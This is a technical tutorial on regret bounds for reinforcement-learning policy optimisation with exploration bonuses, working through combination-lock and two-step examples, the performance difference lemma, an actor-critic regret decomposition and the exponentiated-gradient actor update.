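# Regret bounds for policy optimisation with exploration bonuses

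## The learning problem and what a regret bound promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a learner acts in an unknown environment and uses trial and error to collect more reward. Policy optimisation is a family of methods that directly adjust the rule for choosing actions, in small steps after each batch of experience. Much of deep reinforcement learning relies on it. These small adjustments rarely take the learner to situations it has never met, so the usual remedy is to add an exploration bonus to the estimated value of poorly sampled actions or states, which leads the policy to try them. A regret bound is a proven upper limit on the total reward a learner gives up while it learns. For policy optimisation with exploration bonuses, such a bound shows that the bonuses work in every environment of a given class.

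### An episode, worked through on a small lock

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard setting, the episodic Markov decision process, as follows. There are S states, A actions and a horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. At step h, taking action a in state s earns a reward r_h(s, a) between 0 and 1 and leads to state s′ with probability P_h(s′ | s, a). Rewards and transition probabilities may differ from step to step, but at any given step they depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π_h(a | s) of taking action a in state s at step h. The learner plays K episodes, which for simplicity all start in the same state s_1.

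A simple example is a lock with two buttons and H = 3 presses per episode. At each press one button is right, and the right one may change from press to press. The state is "live" as long as every press so far was right, and "dead" from the first wrong press until the episode ends. Pressing the right button on the last press in the live state earns a reward of 1, and every other press earns 0. There are S = 2 states and A = 2 actions.

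The value V_h^π(s) is the expected reward from step h to the end for a learner in state s that follows π. The action value Q_h^π(s, a) is the same thing except that the learner takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The two determine each other backwards from the end of the episode, starting from V_{H+1}^π = 0:

Q_h^π(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + E[V_{h+1}^π(s′)], where s′ is the random next state,

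V_h^π(s) = Σ_a π_h(a | s) Q_h^π(s, a).

Suppose the policy is uniform, so it presses each button with probability 1/2. At the third press, the correct button has action value 1 and the wrong one has 0, so the live state is worth 1/2. At the second press, the correct button is worth 1/2 and the live state is worth 1/4. At the first press, the correct button is worth 1/4 and the live state is worth 1/8, which is the chance of guessing three buttons in a row.

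The advantage of an action is Q_h^π(s, a) − V_h^π(s), the gain from taking that action once and then following the policy, compared with following the policy from the start. For the right button it is 1/8 at the first press, 1/4 at the second and 1/2 at the third. Occupancy is the probability that a policy visits a given state, or state and action, at a given step. The uniform policy is still live at the third press with probability 1/4, and is live and presses the right button with probability 1/8. Summing occupancy times reward over all states, actions and steps again gives the policy's value, 1/8. A policy that always presses the right button has value 1.

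### Regret, and how many episodes it costs to find a good policy

Let π^k be the policy the learner plays in episode k, and let π⋆ be the comparator policy, usually the best one. The regret after K episodes is

Reg(K) = Σ_{k=1}^{K} [V_1^{π⋆}(s_1) − V_1^{π^k}(s_1)].

The definition uses expected rewards, so luck within an episode does not count. A learner that stays uniform on the three-press lock loses 7/8 every time and has regret 7K/8. Linear growth of this kind means that nothing is improving. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average loss per episode goes to zero. (Many papers count steps, T = HK, where others count episodes, and a √T in their theorems therefore contains a √H.)

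If a theorem gives Reg(K) ≤ C√K, where C may depend on S, A and H but not on K, then a policy drawn uniformly at random from the K played has an expected shortfall against the comparator of Reg(K)/K, which is at most C/√K. This bound falls to ε once K reaches C²/ε². *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Asad and colleagues, 2026) states its guarantees in this form, for a policy that picks one of its predecessors at random. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Policy Optimization* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves a regret of order dH²√K for a problem with d features, which gives d²H⁴/ε² episodes, both up to logarithms.

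The random draw matters because the bound does not guarantee that the last policy is good. Zhou, He and Gu (2020) point out in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Feature Mapping* that an algorithm with small regret makes few mistakes in total but may still make several severe ones.

A guarantee on average over the draw may also be too weak for some purposes. To make the drawn policy ε-optimal with probability 1 − δ, Chen and colleagues apply Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity with mean m exceeds m/δ with probability at most δ. The shortfall is then at most C/(δ√K), so K must grow to C²/(δ²ε²). For δ = 0.01 that is ten thousand times C²/ε². *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) describes a method that needs fewer episodes. It accepts a failure probability of 1/3 in each run, repeats the run about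 3 log(1/δ) times, estimates the value of each drawn policy and keeps the best. Each run takes 9C²/ε² episodes, so the fourteen runs needed for δ = 0.01 take 126C²/ε², plus any episodes used to estimate the values.

Both recipes need a C that the user can work out before starting. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that bounds tailored to the particular problem, which are often much smaller, do not convert in this way. This is because they typically depend on how much worse the second-best actions are than the best, which the learner cannot know when it must decide how long to run.

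A guarantee of finding an ε-optimal policy can also be converted into a regret bound, but with some loss. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) considers a method that finds such a policy and then plays it for all remaining episodes. Choosing ε to balance the regret from searching against the regret from playing an ε-optimal policy gives total regret of order K^(2/3) if the search takes on the order of 1/ε² episodes, and K^(4/5) if it takes on the order of 1/ε⁴. A √K regret bound is stronger than a guarantee of finding an ε-optimal policy because it also limits what the learner loses while searching.

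### The actor-critic loop, and how it gets stuck

An actor-critic learner keeps two objects. The actor is the policy. The critic is a learned estimate Q̂ of the policy's action values. The loop, as Lin and colleagues lay it out, begins with a uniform policy and repeats three steps: play the current policy and record what happens, refit the critic to the recorded data, and shift the actor towards actions with high estimated value. The shift of interest here is the exponentiated-gradient update,

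π_h^{k+1}(a | s) ∝ π_h^k(a | s) · exp(η Q̂_h^k(s, a)),

with step size η: multiply each probability by the exponential of η times the estimated value, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. With η = 1 and the exact values at the first press of the small lock, 1/4 and 0, the right button goes from probability 0.50 to about 0.56. *Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (2021) describes the arrangement as a separate bandit problem in every state, that is, a repeated choice among actions with unknown payoffs, where the critic supplies the payoffs.

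Without a bonus in the critic, the policy cannot improve until it happens to find the reward. If the lock has length H = 20, the uniform policy opens it with probability 2^-20, about once in a million episodes. Until then every recorded reward is 0, so the critic's estimate is 0 for both buttons, the update multiplies both probabilities by exp(0) = 1, and the policy does not change. After 100,000 episodes the chance of having seen the reward is about 9 per cent, and the regret is close to 100,000. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses this "combination lock" to show that the failure is general. Any method that does not adapt its exploration to what it has seen must guess all H buttons at once, which takes on the order of 2^H episodes, or A^H with A actions per step. *PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) lists exponential sample requirements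 of this kind for ordinary policy gradient and for Q-learning with random exploration when the learner always starts from one fixed state.

Plain policy gradient, which moves the policy in whatever direction raises its value fastest, does badly here even with exact derivatives and no sampling noise. At the uniform policy, the derivative of the value with respect to the probability of any one right button is 2^-19, or about two parts in a million. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves a similar result for a chain with four actions, and extends it to higher derivatives. If the right action has probability below 1/4 everywhere and the chain is long, then the gradient and many of the higher derivatives are at most (1/3)^(H/4), while the policy's value is still about H/8 below the best. A tiny gradient therefore doesn't show that a policy is good. *Global Optimality Guarantees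 For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) describes a chain where the learner can settle in a genuine local optimum that is far from the best policy, unless its episodes start from a suitably varied set of states.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* notes that older exploration algorithms solve the same chain with a polynomial number of samples. The exponentiated-gradient update could also solve it if it were given the exact action values of the uniform policy in every state. The right button has the higher value at all twenty presses, so a single update with a large η would open the lock. The critic lacks those values because the learner has no data from the states where they are large.

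An exploration bonus inflates the value of each combination of state, button and step until the learner has tried it often enough. This draws the policy towards untried combinations, so it learns that the dead state is permanent and gets a little further along the live path each time. The twenty-press lock has 2^20 (about a million) button sequences but only 2 × 2 × 20 = 80 such combinations, and with the bonus the amount of exploration needed depends on the smaller number.

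### Rewards, feedback and models

Theorems in this area differ in what they assume, and a bound for one setting says little about another.

Rewards may be fixed, as in the lock, or adversarial. In the adversarial case, the transitions stay the same but the rewards change between episodes. An example is a driver who crosses the same road network every morning while the operator resets the tolls every night, possibly after studying the driver's earlier routes. Cai and colleagues measure regret here against the best single policy in hindsight, which for the driver is the fixed way of driving that would have cost least over all K days. The conversion to an ε-optimal policy no longer applies, because there is no one reward function for a policy to be optimal for.

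In the toll example, full information means that the operator publishes the whole toll table each evening, while bandit feedback means that the driver knows only the tolls paid on the way. Cai and colleagues assume full information, as does *Near-optimal Policy Optimization Algorithms for Learning Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs* (2021). This is a substantial assumption. In the earlier work on adversarial rewards and unknown transitions that Cai and colleagues survey, full information allowed regret of order H^(3/2) S √(AK). Under bandit feedback the rate at that time was H^(9/4) S A^(1/4) K^(3/4), unless every policy was sure to reach every state with some minimum probability. The learner must still explore with full information, since in the twenty-press lock it would know the last button but would still have to find the other nineteen.

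The remaining assumption is about structure. A tabular model assumes none, so the learner keeps separate estimates for each state and action, as one would for the lock, and the bound depends on S and A. This is unworkable when there are very many states, so two linear models use d features instead of a table.

In a linear MDP the learner knows a feature vector φ(s, a) with d entries, and

P_h(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ_h(s′),  r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ_h,

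where μ_h and θ_h are unknown. An example from *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) has features that are nonnegative and sum to one. Each state-action pair is then a known blend of d prototypes, and each prototype has its own unknown distribution over next states. The useful consequence is that the action values of every policy are linear in φ, so a critic can fit them by linear regression.

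In a linear mixture MDP the features also depend on the next state, and

P_h(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a, s′) · θ_h,

with only the d numbers in θ_h unknown. Imagine d simulators of the same system, each wrong in its own way, and suppose that the true transition probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. The learner has the simulators and must find the weights. Zhou and colleagues give a more general version of this example.

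Zhou and colleagues give examples showing that neither model contains the other. The blend of prototypes is not a linear mixture, because the prototypes' next-state distributions are unknown and no fixed list of known features captures them. In the other example, states are real numbers and simulator i draws the next state from a bell curve centred at s + i whose width depends on the action. A weighted average of these simulators is a linear mixture but not a linear MDP, because the bell curve does not split into a factor for (s, a) times a factor for s′. Agarwal and colleagues note that a linear mixture has about d unknowns, few enough to estimate the whole model, whereas a linear MDP has about S · d, so in practice a learner must work without writing the model down. Cai and colleagues use "linear MDP" for what is here called a linear mixture MDP, and Zhou and colleagues call it a linear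 kernel MDP.

Both models include tables as a special case, with one feature per table entry, but the resulting bound can be large. As a linear mixture, a table needs d = S²A, which is 8 for the lock. With H = 20 and ε = 1/2, d²H⁴/ε² gives 41 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, while blind guessing takes about a million. At H = 40, the formula gives about 655 million and blind guessing takes about a trillion. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the number of episodes grows with H than for predicting the number at a given H, because it covers the worst problem of its size and an actual run may need far fewer.

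### The four jobs of a proof

The proof by Cai and colleagues has four steps that any bound of this type needs. The first splits the regret using the performance difference lemma, which writes the gap between two policies as a sum of advantages (in the three-press lock, 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 7/8). Because the actor only uses estimated values, the split leaves a term for the actor's choices, a term for the critic's errors, and some sampling noise that standard inequalities control. The second step bounds the actor's term by showing that exponentiated-gradient updates do nearly as well as the comparator when the critic's values serve as the payoffs. The third makes the critic optimistic by choosing bonuses large enough that, with high probability, each estimated action value is at least the reward plus the expected estimated value of the next state. The critic's errors in the states that the comparator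 visits can then only lower the bound, which matters because the learner may have no data there. The remaining errors are along the learner's own path, and each is at most twice the bonus, so the fourth step sums these bonuses over all K episodes. A bonus shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of relevant visits, so the sum grows as √K.

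## Splitting the regret with the performance difference lemma

Regret compares total rewards over whole episodes, whereas the actor updates action probabilities separately for each state and step. The performance difference lemma connects the two.

### The lemma and its proof

Let π be the learner's policy in some episode and π⋆ the comparator. With a horizon of H steps,

V_1^{π⋆}(s_1) − V_1^π(s_1) = Σ_{h=1}^{H} E_{π⋆}[Q_h^π(s_h, a_h) − V_h^π(s_h)].

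The subscript on E means that the comparator π⋆ chooses the actions throughout the episode. The right-hand side therefore evaluates the learner's advantages at the states and actions generated by π⋆. The lemma holds for any two policies, so π⋆ need not be optimal or even better than the learner's policy.

To prove it, run π⋆ for one episode and write down the learner's value V_h^π(s_h) at each state along the way. The changes in this number from step to step add up to the last value minus the first:

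Σ_h [V_{h+1}^π(s_{h+1}) − V_h^π(s_h)] = 0 − V_1^π(s_1).

Every value in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, and V_{H+1}^π is zero. (The usual name for this cancellation is telescoping.) Now add the reward r_h(s_h, a_h) to each term and average over episodes. The rewards average to V_1^{π⋆}(s_1), because π⋆ collected them, so

V_1^{π⋆}(s_1) − V_1^π(s_1) = Σ_h E_{π⋆}[r_h(s_h, a_h) + V_{h+1}^π(s_{h+1}) − V_h^π(s_h)].

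Given s_h and a_h, the first two terms in the bracket average to Q_h^π(s_h, a_h) by the definition of the action value. The whole bracket therefore averages to the advantage, which completes the proof.

In a two-step example, action L leads from the start to state x and action R leads to state y, with no reward for either. At x, action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives 0. At y, both actions give 0.4. The learner chooses actions uniformly at random, so its value is 0.5 at x, 0.4 at y and 0.45 at the start. The comparator plays L and then a, for a value of 1, so the gap is 0.55. The learner's advantage for L at the start is 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05, and its advantage for a at x is 1 − 0.5 = 0.50. The comparator takes both actions with certainty, so the lemma gives 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55.

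The individual terms can be interpreted using hybrid policies from a proof by Cai and colleagues, which follow the comparator for the first h steps and the learner after that. In the example, the pure learner earns 0.45, the hybrid that plays L and then acts uniformly earns 0.50, and the comparator earns 1. The successive differences are 0.05 and 0.50, the same two advantages. The advantage at step h is thus the gain from letting the comparator make one more decision. The states are the comparator's because it has made all the earlier decisions, and the values are the learner's because it will make all the later ones.

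Much of the literature uses discounted problems. These have no final step, and a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its face value, with γ below 1. The proof is the same, except that the t-th term carries a weight γ^t and the value left over at the far end fades to zero. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, works through this version and leaves the finite-horizon one as an exercise. The result is

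V^{π⋆}(s_0) − V^π(s_0) = Σ_{t≥0} γ^t E_{π⋆}[A^π(s_t, a_t)] = (1/(1−γ)) · E_{(s,a)∼d^{π⋆}}[A^π(s, a)],

where A^π is the advantage and d^{π⋆}(s, a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) is the discounted occupancy of π⋆. The weights γ^t add up to 1/(1−γ), so the factor 1−γ turns the occupancy into a probability distribution and its inverse has to appear in front. In bounds of this kind 1/(1−γ) plays roughly the part that H plays in the episodic setting.

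### Why the learner's own states give the wrong answer

The learner has data only from its own episodes, but averaging the same advantages over the states it visits can understate the gap. In the example, this means keeping the comparator's choice of action in each state but weighting x and y by 1/2 each. The advantages at y are zero, so the total is 0.05 + 0.50/2 = 0.30, little more than half of the true gap.

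The number 0.30 does have a meaning. Suppose that at every decision the learner follows the comparator with probability α and its old policy otherwise. It then plays L with probability (1+α)/2, and likewise a at x, and its value works out to

0.45 + 0.30α + 0.25α².

So 0.30 is the slope at α = 0, the rate of improvement from a very small step towards the comparator. The slope does not include the other 0.25, which comes from taking L more often and also choosing better once at x.

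Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the lemma in its discounted form and pointed out this discrepancy, which they call a measure mismatch. They call the average over the learner's own states the policy advantage. It determines how fast a small change improves the policy, whereas the distance to the best policy depends on the average over the best policy's states. Kakade's doctoral thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003), has a section on performance differences in the chapter "The 'Mismeasure' of Reinforcement Learning".

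The mismatch can be much larger than 0.30 against 0.55. If y instead gives a reward of 0.5 and the learner plays L only one time in a hundred, states x and y have the same value under the learner's policy. L then has no advantage, and the only positive advantage is the 0.50 for action a at x. Its average over the states the learner visits is 0.005, while the true gap is 0.50. Kakade and Langford show that the mismatch can grow during training. In their two-state example, ordinary gradient ascent improves the policy in the first state, which makes visits to the second rarer. The long-run share of time in the second state falls from 0.2 to as little as 10^-7, while the average reward stays nearly flat.

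Kakade and Langford also show that if no policy has a policy advantage above ε, then the gap to the best policy is at most ε/(1−γ) times the largest ratio between the best policy's occupancy of a state and the learner's. The two-step version of this bound is exact in the modified example, where the policy advantage is 0.005, the ratio at x is 100, and the product is 0.50. To keep the ratio small, they assume that the learner can restart from a spread of states. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, stops after a number of updates that does not depend on the restart distribution, but the quality of the final policy does depend on it. In the setting of these regret bounds, every episode begins at s_1, and the exploration bonus replaces restarts.

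There is a correct identity that uses the learner's states, but it needs the comparator's advantages. Swapping the two policies in the lemma gives

V_1^{π⋆}(s_1) − V_1^π(s_1) = −Σ_h E_π[Q_h^{π⋆}(s_h, a_h) − V_h^{π⋆}(s_h)].

Under the comparator's values in the original example, R at the start has advantage 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 and b at x has advantage −1. The uniform learner takes R with probability 1/2, and reaches x and plays b with probability 1/4, so the gap is again 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. This version uses states for which the learner has data, but it needs the values of a policy that the learner has never played. An actor-critic method estimates the values of its own policy, so its analysis uses the first version and has to handle unfamiliar states.

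### One expert algorithm per state

Even if a learner does not know which states an average is taken over, it can control that average by doing well in every state at once.

To see why this is enough, write the advantage in terms of the two policies' action probabilities. For functions f and g of the action, let ⟨f, g⟩ = Σ_a f(a) g(a). The learner's value V_h^π(s) is the average of Q_h^π(s, a) over its own actions, so averaging the advantage over the comparator's actions gives ⟨Q_h^π(s, ·), π⋆_h(· | s) − π_h(· | s)⟩. Summing over episodes, when the action values are exact,

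Reg(K) = Σ_h E_{π⋆}[ Σ_k ⟨Q_h^{π^k}(s_h, ·), π⋆_h(· | s_h) − π_h^k(· | s_h)⟩ ].

The comparator and the transitions stay the same in every episode, so the comparator's occupancy does too, and the sum over k can go inside the expectation. For a fixed state and step, the inner sum is the regret in a simpler problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses a probability distribution over A options, traditionally called experts, and then sees the reward each would have given. The regret compares the learner's total reward with that of a fixed choice. If an algorithm for this problem keeps the inner sum below B in every state and at every step, then Reg(K) ≤ HB whatever the comparator's occupancy is, because the average over states at each of the H steps cannot exceed B.

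*Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) applies this idea to rewards that an adversary may change at every step. The learner knows the transitions and sees the whole reward function after each step. The method runs a separate expert algorithm in each state, so a problem with 100 states and 2 actions needs 100 small algorithms with two options each. Treating each deterministic policy as one expert would require A^S experts, or about 10^30 in the same problem. The regret bound would also grow with the square root of the number of states, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of experts. The bounds from the per-state method do not depend on the number of states, a result the same three authors had announced in *Experts in a Markov Decision Process* (2004).

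The payoffs in each state have to be action values rather than immediate rewards, because the immediate rewards for L and R at the start of the x/y problem are both zero. Action values depend on what the policy does later, so the payoffs change whenever the actor changes, even if the rewards stay fixed. The proof therefore needs a guarantee that holds for arbitrary payoff sequences, not just for payoffs drawn from one fixed distribution.

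Even-Dar and colleagues study one unbroken run instead of episodes, so their bound depends on a mixing time τ, which measures how quickly a policy's effect on the current state wears off. *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (2019) reports the bound as τ²√(T ln A), up to a constant, where T is the number of steps, while Cai and colleagues report it with τ in place of τ². The expert algorithms must also change their probabilities slowly, because the learner's current state depends on the policies it followed earlier. In the episodic setting, the return to s_1 removes this dependence.

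Policy optimisation in the style of Cai and colleagues has the same structure, although this is hard to see from its usual description. The actor maximises an estimate of the new policy's value minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy. The estimate averages over the old policy's states, so even with exact action values, the comparator's estimated value in the x/y problem would be 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75 instead of 1. But the gain and the penalty are sums over states with the same weights, and each state's action probabilities can be chosen separately. The exponentiated-gradient update is therefore the best choice in every state with positive weight, regardless of how large the weight is. Cai and colleagues also apply this update in states the old policy never visits, so the error in the estimate does not carry over to the regret analysis.

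### When the critic is only an estimate

The argument so far assumes exact action values, but the learner only has a critic Q̂^k. Define the critic's state value as its average over the learner's own actions,

V̂_h^k(s) = Σ_a π_h^k(a | s) Q̂_h^k(s, a), with V̂_{H+1}^k = 0,

and the Bellman error as the reward plus the expected estimated value of the next state, minus the estimated action value:

ξ_h^k(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + E[V̂_{h+1}^k(s′)] − Q̂_h^k(s, a).

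The Bellman error is zero everywhere exactly when the critic equals the true action values of π^k. A positive error means the critic's value for the action is too low relative to its own estimates one step later, and a negative error means it is too high.

The telescoping argument never used the fact that the numbers along the path were true values. Run any policy ρ, write down V̂_h^k(s_h) at each step, and the same cancellation gives

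V_1^ρ(s_1) − V̂_1^k(s_1) = Σ_h E_ρ[Q̂_h^k(s_h, a_h) − V̂_h^k(s_h)] + Σ_h E_ρ[ξ_h^k(s_h, a_h)],

because the reward plus the expected next estimate is now Q̂_h^k + ξ_h^k instead of Q_h^π. *Approximate Planning*, a chapter of lecture notes on reinforcement learning theory, presents a discounted version of this as the most general form of the lemma, and applies it twice. With ρ = π⋆, the first sum compares the comparator's actions with the learner's according to the critic. With ρ = π^k, the first sum is zero, because V̂_h^k is the average of Q̂_h^k over exactly those actions. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes V̂_1^k(s_1) and leaves

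V_1^{π⋆}(s_1) − V_1^{π^k}(s_1)
= Σ_h E_{π⋆}[⟨Q̂_h^k(s_h, ·), π⋆_h(· | s_h) − π_h^k(· | s_h)⟩] (actor term under the comparator)
+ Σ_h E_{π⋆}[ξ_h^k(s_h, a_h)] (Bellman error under the comparator)
− Σ_h E_{π^k}[ξ_h^k(s_h, a_h)] (Bellman error under the learner).

Summing over k gives the regret. Lin and colleagues use this decomposition in their proofs, and Cai and colleagues use the same one apart from a sampling term.

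We can check the decomposition with a critic for the x/y problem that is correct except that it values b at x at 0.2 instead of 0 and carries this error back to the start. It then values x at (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, L at 0.6, R at 0.4 and the start at 0.5. Under these values, the comparator's choice of L is 0.10 better than the learner's average, and its choice of a at x is 0.40 better, so the actor term is 0.50. The only nonzero Bellman error is −0.2, for b at x. The comparator never plays b, so its expected Bellman error is 0. The learner reaches x and plays b with probability 1/4, so its expected Bellman error is −0.05, and subtracting this adds 0.05. The total is 0.50 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.55.

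The critic in this check is nearly accurate, but the identity holds for any critic. The table shows the regret split for the uniform learner with four critics, each of which propagates its values back to the start.

| Critic | Actor term | Bellman error, comparator | Minus Bellman error, learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Values b at x at 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
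| Values a at x at 0 | −0.20 | 1.00 | −0.25 | 0.55 |
| Values everything at 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.45 | 0.55 |

With the all-zero critic, the Bellman error is the reward, and the identity reduces to writing the gap as 1 − 0.45. The decomposition therefore doesn't bound the regret by itself, and a regret bound comes from an algorithm that bounds all three terms.

### What the algorithm must do about each term

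For the actor term, the algorithm must have low regret in every state when the critic's values are the payoffs, for the same reasons as with exact values. The expert guarantee holds as long as these payoffs stay within a known range, even though they may be quite wrong and may change abruptly as the critic learns. Cai et al. and Lin et al. both clip the critic at step h to between 0 and H − h + 1, the maximum remaining reward. The next section bounds this term.

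The Bellman error under the comparator is harder to deal with, because the learner may have no data where the comparator goes. Suppose again that the critic assigns a the value 0 at x, as it might if the learner had never tried a there. The actor term is −0.20, so by the critic's estimates the learner already does better than the comparator. The critic assigns R a higher value than L, so the exponentiated-gradient update shifts probability towards R. Suppose the learner ends up always playing R before it has tried a. Its own Bellman error is then zero, since the critic's values are correct for R and y, and the actor term is −0.40. The learner still loses 0.60 in every episode because the Bellman error under the comparator is 1.00, and it can't detect this error from its own data.

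More data from the same policy would not help. Optimism fixes this by keeping the Bellman error at or below zero in every state, including those that only the comparator visits. If a bonus makes the critic assign a value of 1 to both actions at x until the learner has tried them, then L looks worth 1. For the learner that always plays R, the split becomes 0.60 + 0 + 0. The gap is the same, but all of it is now in the actor term, which the next updates will reduce by moving probability to L.

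That optimism increases the bound through the remaining term, the Bellman error under the learner, which enters with a minus sign. Whenever the learner takes an action that the critic overvalues, the overvaluation adds to the bound. Here only the size of the error matters, and the learner has the data to reduce it, because each visit that adds to the regret also provides an observation of the overvalued action. The bonus must cover the estimation error everywhere but still shrink quickly at the state-action pairs the learner visits. The section on the critic describes how to construct such a bonus.

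Papers differ in how they write this last term. Lin and colleagues keep the expectation over the learner's episodes, as above. Cai and colleagues use the Bellman errors at the states and actions that occurred in episode k, because bonuses shrink only where visits happened. In the x/y check, this gives −0.2 in the quarter of episodes where the learner plays b at x, and 0 in the rest. This choice adds a sum of random fluctuations, two for each step of each episode (one for the draw of the action and one for the draw of the next state). Each has mean zero given the past and is at most 2H in size, so with high probability the 2HK fluctuations add up to no more than order H^(3/2)√K, up to a logarithmic factor. Cai and colleagues also point out that the decomposition does not use their linear model, which is needed only to bound the Bellman errors.

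### Common mistakes

The x/y problem helps catch errors in a derivation, since most errors change the total. The reference case is the critic that estimates the value of action b in state x as 0.2, for which the correct split is 0.50 + 0 + 0.05.

Averaging the actor term over the learner's states gives 0.10 + 0.40/2 = 0.30 instead of 0.50, and a total of 0.35. This mistake is easy to make because the actor maximises an objective that is averaged over the learner's states.

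Sign errors often come from copying the error term out of the loss function. Cai and colleagues, Lin and colleagues and *Approximate Planning* all define the error in these identities as the target minus the estimate. The order doesn't matter once the error is squared, and *Approximate Planning* writes its mean-squared Bellman error with the estimate first. Someone who copies that difference into the identity gets 0.50 + 0 − 0.05 = 0.45. The condition for optimism also reverses, so a critic that meets the reversed condition is pessimistic.

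Another error is to use the critic's total error, Q_h^π − Q̂_h, in place of the Bellman error. The critic's estimate for L is 0.6 and the true value is 0.5, but the Bellman error there is 0 because 0.6 follows correctly from the critic's estimates at x. Using total errors counts the mistake about b twice, once at x and again at the start. The comparator's and the learner's sums then both equal −0.10 and cancel, which leaves 0.50.

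The critic must also estimate the values of the policy in the actor term. Q-learning, for instance, computes values as if the best-looking action follows, so it would value x at 1 and L at 1. The identity defines V̂ with the learner's probabilities, which give x a value of 0.5 and L a Bellman error of −0.5. The actor term is 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80, and including the Bellman errors gives the correct gap of 0.80 − 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.55. The final 0.25 remains in every episode for as long as the learner stays uniform, however much data it collects. Setting the Bellman errors to zero because the Q-learning critic satisfies its own equation exactly would wrongly give a gap of 0.80.

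A critic that is one update out of date causes a different problem: it can be too pessimistic even if it was exact before the update. If the critic is exact for the uniform learner and the actor then raises the probability of a at x to 0.8, state x becomes worth 0.8, but the old critic's value for L is still 0.5, so the Bellman error of L is +0.3. Cai and colleagues avoid this by evaluating π^k first and then using that evaluation, Q̂^k, to form π^{k+1}. The actor term therefore pairs Q̂^k with π^k, not π^{k+1}.

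The factors of γ and 1−γ also need care in discounted problems. Sun's occupancy sums to 1, and the lemma has 1/(1−γ) in front. *Approximate Planning* leaves the 1−γ out of the occupancy, so its lemma has no such factor. Combining one convention's occupancy with the other's formula changes the answer by a factor of 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. *Approximate Planning* also omits the γ in front of the expected next value when it states the general lemma, although it includes the γ in the proof. With γ = 0.9, an exact critic for the uniform learner gives L a value of 0.45, and the formula without γ gives a Bellman error of 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 when the true error is zero.

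## Choosing and bounding the actor's update

The actor term compares the comparator's actions with the learner's under the critic's values, and the actor's update has to keep this term small in every state.

### Where the update comes from

Fix one state and one step, and write π for the current action probabilities there and Q̂ for the critic's values. Putting all the probability on the highest-valued action would maximise ⟨Q̂, p⟩, but the critic changes from episode to episode. The actor therefore maximises the estimated value minus a penalty for moving away from π:

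maximise η⟨Q̂, p⟩ − KL(p ‖ π) over all probability distributions p.

The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)). It is zero when p = q, positive otherwise, and infinite if an action has positive probability under p but zero probability under q.

To solve the problem, let Z = Σ_a π(a) exp(ηQ̂(a)) and π′(a) = π(a) exp(ηQ̂(a))/Z, which is the exponentiated-gradient update. Taking logarithms gives ηQ̂(a) = log(π′(a)/π(a)) + log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives, for every p,

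η⟨Q̂, p⟩ − KL(p ‖ π) = log Z − KL(p ‖ π′).

Only the last term depends on p, and it vanishes at p = π′, so π′ is the unique solution.

In the x/y problem, the exact values at x are 1 for a and 0 for b. Starting from the uniform policy with η = 1, the update raises the probability of a from 0.5 to 0.73 and the objective from 0.50 to 0.62. Putting all the probability on a would lower the objective to 0.31, because the penalty for leaving the uniform policy would be log 2.

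### The same update under two other names

Applying the update repeatedly from a uniform start multiplies the exponentials together, so

π_h^{k+1}(a | s) ∝ exp(η Σ_{i≤k} Q̂_h^i(s, a)).

This is Hedge, the classical expert algorithm that weights each option by the exponential of its total past payoff, run separately in each state and at each step. (An implementation can compute these probabilities from stored critics or fit an explicit policy to them, a choice that a later section takes up.)

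Natural policy gradient leads to the same formula by a different route. A softmax policy has one parameter θ_h(s, a) per state, action and step, and chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(θ_h(s, a)). The plain gradient of the policy's value with respect to θ_h(s, a) is d_h(s) π_h(a | s) A_h(s, a), where d_h(s) is the policy's occupancy of s and A_h its advantage. Natural policy gradient multiplies this gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. For a softmax policy, the matrix turns a vector v into

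d_h(s) π_h(a | s) [v(a) − Σ_b π_h(b | s) v(b)].

Setting v equal to the advantages gives the plain gradient, because advantages average to zero under the policy. The natural gradient is therefore the advantage, and each update adds ηA_h(s, a) to θ_h(s, a). In each state, advantages and action values differ by a constant that cancels when the policy is renormalised, so this is the exponentiated-gradient update.

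*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves the discounted version and notes that the state distribution cancels. With exact values, this cancellation removes the tiny gradients of the twenty-press lock. At the last press, the factor of 2^-19 cancels, leaving the right button's advantage of 1/2.

### How PPO and TRPO differ

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) are the closest methods in common use. Cai and colleagues say that PPO solves the same KL-regularised problem and that TRPO solves an equivalent constrained one, but this is true only of idealised versions of both methods.

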